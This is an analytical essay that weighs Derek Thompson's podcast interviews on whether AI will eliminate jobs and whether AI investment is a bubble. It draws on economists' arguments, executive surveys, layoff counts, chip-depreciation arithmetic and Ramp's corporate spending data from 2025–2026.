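Six days later, Thompson and Imas argued against the jobs apocalypse, but Thompson first asked for the best case for it. In the excerpt from The Ringer, Imas starts with the economist David Ricardo, who at first thought machinery would make everyone better off. Around 1820 he changed his mind, in a chapter called "On Machinery", because he could not see what would become of the workers it replaced. His fear did not come true, though Paul Samuelson defended his logic in the 1989 paper "Ricardo Was Right".

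Imas thought Philip Trammell had made the best modern version of the argument. Trammell expects AI to make existing goods cheap and to invent a huge variety of new ones, such as immersive concerts without human performers. People would spend more and more of their money on these products, and the share going to human labour would fall towards zero.

The traditional reply is that people who fear machines commit the *lump-of-labour fallacy* by assuming there is a fixed amount of work to do. When machinery made food cheaper, families had money left for other things, and people who would once have farmed found jobs supplying those things. The episode notes make the same point about AI, suggesting it may be redirecting people "toward entirely new industries and opportunities". Trammell does not commit the fallacy. He agrees that spending will move to new products, but he expects AI to make those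 too.

Demand for the original product can also grow. The *Jevons paradox* is named for William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power was worth using for more purposes. Cheaper software might similarly lead businesses to order so much more of it that they need more programmers. According to the notes, employment in software engineering was still growing in May 2026, which is consistent with the paradox but could have other causes.

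A third argument is that the tasks within a job depend on one another. A legal contract with one wrong clause is worth little, however well AI drafted the rest, so the person who catches the error becomes more valuable. The economist Ben Jones argues in Love's podcast, *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, that automation always leaves bottlenecks only people can solve. Amodei has moved towards this view. In May 2025 he warned that half of all junior office jobs might disappear, but a year later, according to Lichtenberg, he argued that when AI takes over 90 percent of a job, people all move to the remaining 10 percent.

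Whether that keeps people employed depends on sales. Suppose a product requires ten one-hour tasks and AI takes over nine of them.

| Illustration | Units sold | Hours of labour per unit | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| After AI, same sales | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| After AI, sales rise tenfold | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| After AI, sales rise twelvefold | 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 |

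Total hours fall unless sales rise at least tenfold. If sales rise twelvefold, hours rise by 20 percent. If labour were the only cost, AI were free and the price fell in proportion to the labour saved, customers buying ten times as much would spend the same total as before. A tenfold rise in sales is easier to imagine for software, which businesses may want in far greater quantities, than for tax returns, since most people need only one a year.

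The remaining task may also grow. Narayanan compares work to a sandwich in which the meat shrinks while the bun, meaning checking and supervision, gets bigger. If checking the AI's work added an hour per unit in the illustration, a fivefold rise in sales would be enough to preserve the hours. Jones also warns of a nightmare scenario involving mediocre AI rather than superintelligence. In the illustration, such AI could do harm if it replaced nine hours of work but cost almost as much as the workers. The price would barely fall, customers would buy little more, and most of the hours would disappear.

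Korinek's AGI case drops the assumption that some task still needs a human. If AI also does the tenth task, the product needs no labour however much of it is sold, so neither the Jevons paradox nor the bottleneck helps workers. New industries help them only if those industries need people for something AGI cannot do. Greenberg's interview with Korinek, *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (Greenberg, 2026), includes the question of what changes when labour stops being the main bottleneck in production.

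Some work might survive even then because customers want a person to do it, whether or not a machine could make the same product. Imas's example is Starbucks, which automated much of its service in the early 2020s to make it faster and more uniform. A few years later its chief executive decided this had gone too far, and the company brought back more baristas and handwritten names on cups.

In principle, the example counters Trammell's argument, because AI cannot supply human attention, however many products it invents. But Starbucks's customers still earned wages. Most of today's workforce would stay employed in an economy with AGI only if customers spent a large part of their income on human company and craft, and one coffee chain's change of strategy is too little evidence that they would.

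### What executives expect

The notes to the Imas episode mention surveys in which most executives expect AI to create jobs or have little effect on hiring. The notes don't name a survey, but the description fits *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They used existing business panels, three of them run by central banks. The American panel doesn't pay its members, and staff at the Atlanta Federal Reserve check their identities.

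The executives estimated AI's effect on employment at their own firms, choosing from five answers ranging from an increase of more than 5 percent to a cut of more than 5 percent. More than 90 percent reported no effect over the previous three years. For the next three, 63 percent expected no effect, 18 percent a small cut and 8 percent a large one. The remaining 11 percent or so expected an increase. Thompson's notes are right about the majority but obscure that more than twice as many executives expected cuts as expected increases.

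The average forecast was that employment would fall by 0.7 percent over three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expected a fall of 1.2 percent, while employees in the United States expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. The executives' figures are far from a collapse in employment, but they leave out jobs at new firms and the extra spending that higher productivity might bring. Executives could also be wrong about a technology changing this fast. In Britain, the expected cut grew from 0.8 to 1.4 percent in less than a year.

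### The junior work that trains experts

Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British executives who expected cuts how they would make them. About two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people rather than losing existing staff. Reduced hiring would particularly hurt people looking for a first job. Thompson's conversations with Ethan Mollick, a management professor at Wharton, relate to this problem.

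In the notes to Mollick's October 2025 episode, *What Happens When AI Learns to Do Our Jobs*, Thompson wrote that people were using AI to make themselves more productive "or even, at times, obsolete". Mollick returned with a new book, *Co-Existence*, on 20 October 2026 for *AI Is Smarter Than Ever. So Where's the Revolution?*. This time Thompson described a more specific danger: AI makes experts more powerful while automating the junior work through which people become experts.

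A trainee lawyer learns to recognise dangerous clauses by reading hundreds of contracts. A senior lawyer with AI may no longer need the trainee, which would save the firm a salary. If every firm does the same, the profession will eventually run short of senior lawyers, but no firm has much reason to pay for training that could benefit a competitor. Keeping the trainees and giving them AI may not be enough, because, according to the notes, students who use AI perform better but learn less. Mollick and Thompson discussed whether some of the difficulty is worth preserving.

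This makes the interdependence of tasks less reassuring. The task left for a person, such as judging whether the AI's answer is right, often takes experience that people may have gained by doing the tasks AI has taken over.

The evidence that AI is already harming young workers is mixed. Yotzov and colleagues cite a payroll study in which Erik Brynjolfsson and others estimated that generative AI had cut the relative employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 by 16 percent in the most exposed occupations. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026 and says AI may be partly responsible. But a Brookings review describes research by Eckhardt and Goldschlag in which unemployment rose less for workers in exposed occupations. Iscenko and Millet, whose study the review also covers, found that job advertisements had fallen more in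 exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt new graduates most, whatever its cause.

### Employment in late 2026

American employment figures show no jobs apocalypse so far. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026. But the month was worse than that rate suggests. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and unemployment fell because the labour force, which excludes jobless people who have stopped looking for work, shrank by about 178,000.

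The economist Carl Weinberg called the report "awesomely strong" because he thought almost everyone who wanted a job had one. Wage growth doesn't fit that explanation very well. Wages grew 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, and a shortage of workers would normally push pay up faster.

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Lichtenberg. That averages about 5,000 a month. By comparison, American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, and it relies on companies to give the true reason for a layoff. In June, Goldman used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects.

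Companies' explanations for layoffs also change quickly. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced job cuts that companies blamed on AI in May, the month of the Imas interview, but only 1,265 in October. A change in AI's ability to replace people can't explain a 97 percent drop in five months, so the totals must partly reflect when companies chose to restructure and what they told the public.

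Goldman also estimated that construction employment connected to data centres was 319,000 above trend. Subtracting the layoffs from this figure would not give AI's net effect on jobs. The estimate is not a count of workers, the work ends when the buildings are finished, and a marketing assistant who loses a job can't easily become an electrician.

Employment totals are least useful for predicting what happens next. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman's economists expect another year of little hiring and little firing before AI displaces more people. One of them, Joseph Briggs, estimates that up to 9 percent of workers could lose their jobs to AI over the whole transition. He found that most job losses from automation happen in downturns. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in each of four recessions since the early 1980s and did not recover afterwards.

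Amodei forecast unemployment of 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, a period that ends in May 2030. A recession before then would test Thompson's optimism more than the calm of 2026, because employers would cut jobs and then have to decide which ones still needed a person.

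## Whether AI investment is a bubble

AI investment could be a bubble even if AI works well, because investors need their money back within years and a new technology may take decades to reach its full value. Railways are the usual example. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Thompson (2026) in *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* that about half of the track miles American companies built at the mid-nineteenth-century peak were later abandoned. The overbuilding led to repeated financial crashes, but railways also helped to settle the western United States.

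In 2025 Thompson expected AI to produce a bubble first and a revolution later. He relied on the economist Carlota Perez, who argues that general-purpose technologies tend to follow this course. Companies can't coordinate their spending to match future demand, so they build too much and many of them fail. A long period of growth follows as other firms learn to use what those companies built.

### Kedrosky's case for a bubble

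Kedrosky first made his case on 23 September 2025, in The Ringer's *This Is How the AI Bubble Could Burst* (2025). Introducing the transcript in *This Is How the AI Bubble Will Pop*, Thompson (2025) wrote that technology companies would spend about $400 billion on AI infrastructure that year. By comparison, the Apollo programme cost about $300 billion in today's money over roughly a decade. American consumers were spending only $12 billion a year on AI services.

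That comparison exaggerates the gap, because businesses pay for AI too. The investor Azeem Azhar put total AI revenue for 2025 at about $60 billion, which still left spending at six to seven times revenue. *Why AI Is Not a Bubble* (Thompson, 2025) compares this with spending-to-revenue ratios of about four for telecom companies in the dot-com boom and two for railways in the 1870s.

Kedrosky also worried about how companies were financing the boom. The hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, were moving some of their spending into *special purpose vehicles*, separate legal entities that keep the cost off the parent company's books. Thompson added the example of Oracle, whose shares jumped 25 percent after OpenAI promised it $60 billion a year for computing. OpenAI did not yet earn that much, and Oracle would have to borrow heavily to build the facilities.

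A bubble can do damage before it bursts. Kedrosky said that private equity firms prefer a few very large investments in data centres to many small ones in factories, which makes it harder for small manufacturers to raise money. He thought the telecom boom of the 1990s had hurt American manufacturing in the same way.

Much of the argument depends on how long chips last. Hyperscalers typically spread the cost of chips and data centres over five years in their accounts, but Thompson wrote that most analysts expected them to replace their most advanced chips every two or three years.

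Suppose companies spend $500 billion on data centres. Kedrosky put chips at about 60 percent of the cost, so $300 billion would go on chips. To recover that, the chips must earn $60 billion a year if they last five years, or $100 billion a year if they last three, not counting the cost of power, staff and interest. A company that spread the cost over five years when the chips lasted only three would report just $180 billion of it while they were working. It would have to report the other $120 billion after the chips had stopped earning anything, while it was also paying for replacements.

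### Azhar's answer

By October, so many people agreed with Kedrosky that Thompson became uneasy. Jeff Bezos and OpenAI's board chairman, Bret Taylor, were calling AI a bubble. Thompson asks in the notes to *Everybody Thinks AI Is a Bubble. What If They're Wrong?* (dated 17 October on Play Podcasts) whether there is a bubble of people calling AI a bubble. He reports that his guest, Azhar, thinks there is.

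The bubble theory's popularity is a poor reason to reject it. Thompson pointed out in his newsletter that investors kept buying AI shares, so hardly anyone was acting as if they believed the theory. But people who expect a crash may keep their shares, hoping to sell just before it.

Azhar's ratio compares one year's spending with the same year's revenue, although the chips will earn money for several years. A better test of whether AI investment is a bubble has to consider revenue growth. If revenue doubled every year for three years, it would rise from $60 billion to $480 billion, more than the industry spent in 2025, but the ratio alone cannot show whether that will happen.

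According to the notes, Thompson gives his verdict at the end of the show, but they don't include it. He said the following March that for most of 2025 he had believed AI investment was a bubble, even when industry insiders fiercely disagreed, so Azhar probably did not change Thompson's mind for long.

### Why AI agents changed Thompson's mind

AI agents did more to change it. In January 2026 Thompson asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search the American Time Use Survey and make ten graphs of how fathers' childcare had changed. The agent took about five minutes. He sent the graphs to an economist who does similar work, and the economist spent several hours getting almost identical results.

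Thompson concluded that economists, bankers and consultants would soon be running agents all day. Agents use large numbers of *tokens*, the small units of text that AI companies charge for, so revenue and demand for chips would rise. In the notes to his interview with Jack Clark, he put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $9 billion in December 2025 and nearly $20 billion in March 2026. OpenAI was reportedly adding $1 billion of annualized revenue a week. When Kedrosky returned on 17 March, Thompson said he had lowered his odds of a bubble from about 80 percent to 40.

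Annualized revenue projects a recent period over a full year, so Anthropic had not earned $20 billion. Forecast industry spending for 2026 had passed $700 billion, about $300 billion more than in 2025, while Anthropic had added about $11 billion in annualized revenue. Its revenue was growing much faster than industry spending in percentage terms, but from a far smaller base.

Kedrosky agreed that agents were important, but he thought programmers' use of them was a misleading guide to everyone else's. An agent can test whether its code works and correct it, and writing software creates a need for more code, such as tests. Marketing often has no right answer to check against. Much office work also shortens text, for example by turning a long report into a few bullet points. Even if every office worker used AI, they might buy far fewer tokens than programmers do.

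Thompson found this compelling. He mentioned the possible reply that cheap tokens would lead people to invent new work that used more of them (a version of the Jevons paradox), but he didn't want to base his argument on jobs nobody had imagined yet.

Thompson's reply on chips was stronger. In September Kedrosky had argued that chips were more like bananas than steel rails, because companies would have to keep replacing them. Thompson now cited the investor Gavin Baker, who found that Nvidia's H100 chips, about four years old, had recently become more expensive to rent. Some six-year-old A100 chips were still running at full capacity. If chips last six years, the annual bill in the illustration falls to $50 billion.

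Kedrosky answered that training a new model wears chips out faster than running a finished one. He compared training to racing a car for 24 hours at Le Mans, and running a model to a grandmother driving to church. He also said Nvidia was limiting supply and start-ups such as Taalas were developing chips that would run models much more cheaply. Baker's rental prices are good evidence that old chips can still earn money, but they come from a period of shortage. If demand weakened or better chips became plentiful, customers would probably drop the oldest ones first.

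They also disagreed about debt. Thompson said defenders of the boom argue that railways were often start-ups, whereas some of the richest companies in history are building AI. Kedrosky thought their wealth created a different problem. Lenders and landlords feel safe dealing with a hyperscaler, so they extend more credit, but a rich customer can bargain ruthlessly when a data centre lease comes up for renewal. By his account, AI was already taking more than half of free cash flow at some of the largest companies. (Free cash flow is normally the money left after running costs and investment, so he presumably meant the cash available before investment.) A growing share of the spending was coming from debt, including *private credit*, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks.

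Shareholders had begun to punish companies for announcing more AI spending, but spending kept rising. Kedrosky explained that the first company to stop would look as if it had given up on becoming one of the few eventual winners. Each company may therefore be acting sensibly even if together they build too much, a situation he called a "rational bubble".

### Who pays for AI

Seven months later, Thompson interviewed Ara Kharazian, who had data on Kedrosky's claim about programmers. Kharazian is an economist at Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bill payments, and can see what its business customers spend on AI. In the notes to the episode, *The AI Story Wall Street Doesn't Want to Hear* (23 October 2026), Thompson reduces the bubble question to supply and demand. The debt is manageable if businesses keep paying more each year, but otherwise, he writes, the chips could be like trains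 "built to serve towns that never materialized".

Ramp's figures show very large differences between firms. The July figures below come from PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026), and the October figures come from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

| Firms, ranked by AI spending | Per employee, July 2026 | Per employee, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
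| Top 1 percent (median) | $7,400 | $10,200 |
| Top 10 percent | About $650 | $801 |
| Median firm | Under $13 | $16.32 |

At October's rate, the median firm would spend about $196 per employee a year on AI. In March, Thompson had imagined 100 million knowledge workers each using thousands of dollars' worth of AI.

Kharazian found that 1 percent of businesses supplied 80 percent of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. Most were venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Some of the revenue that seems to justify investment in AI may therefore depend on investors continuing to fund these companies, many of which could cut spending at once in a downturn.

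More businesses are at least trying AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in Ramp's data were paying for it in September. That share is about twice the Census Bureau's figure for workplaces using AI, so the businesses Ramp covers are probably keener on AI than most.

Total spending has slowed sharply. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report, gives growth of 42 percent in July and 1.5 percent across August and September. Kharazian reported a rise of 1.65 percent in October. Businesses were still interested, though. The average price of a token fell by 21 percent in a month, so they would have had to use over a quarter more tokens to keep spending level. Cheaper AI is good for customers but makes it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic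 to repay their investors, a danger Kharazian had raised earlier in October in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (2026).

Ramp's data mostly support Kedrosky on programmers. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the October spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. Demand may be spreading to customer support, whose share rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent, but Kharazian expects support teams to rely on cheaper models.

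The data also give little support to the idea that agents work around the clock. If businesses used AI evenly through the week, about 14 percent of tokens would be used on Sundays. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as for ordinary card purchases. He concluded that employees still start and supervise most of the work. The share could have fallen because weekday use grew faster, even if agents did no less on Sundays.

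### Spending and share prices in 2026

Slower growth in customers' spending matters because that spending has to repay a very large investment. In March Thompson wrote that AI spending in 2026 was larger, as a share of GDP, than the combined peak annual spending on the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the interstate highways, the electricity boom of the 1940s and key public works of the 1930s. The federal government paid for most of those projects, but private companies are paying for most of the AI boom and need a return.

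Anthropic went public in November, and its shares performed poorly at first. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*, attributes this to nearly $1 trillion in future spending commitments, which the company could meet only with unprecedented revenue growth. The commitments are about 50 times the annualized revenue Thompson reported in March, though this compares future payments with one year's revenue at an outdated rate.

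Chipmakers have done better from the boom than their customers. In Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (June 2026), the analyst Jim Covello said that businesses buying AI, the companies making models and the hyperscalers had yet to show a return on their spending. He thought the economics had become more questionable over the previous two years.

A fall in share prices is weak evidence about what AI will eventually do, because share prices reflect expected profits, which can fall for reasons unrelated to whether AI works. After the Democrats won the midterms, investors sold SpaceXAI because of Elon Musk's ties to the Trump administration. Kharazian thought they had overreacted. The share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI had just risen by 2.2 percentage points to 6.3 percent. Competition can also cut an AI company's profits by making its product cheaper, which helps the technology spread.

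In March, Kedrosky described how he expected a crash to unfold. Trouble in private credit would come first, then a steep fall in orders for Nvidia's chips, because customers had over-ordered to keep their place in the queue. Owners of half-used data centres would sell tokens at almost any price that helped to cover their fixed costs. The price of AI would then fall even faster, and AI could disrupt office work sooner than if the boom had continued.

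Thompson gave the dot-com crash as a precedent. Many of the companies that laid fibre-optic cable failed, but Netflix later used the cable to deliver films. *AI's double bubble trouble*, from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, questions whether the AI boom will leave lasting infrastructure, as earlier booms left railway tracks and power grids. Chips make up most of a data centre's cost and age much faster than cable, although the buildings and power connections should last longer. A crash could also delay more capable AI if the laboratories still needed investors' money to train it.
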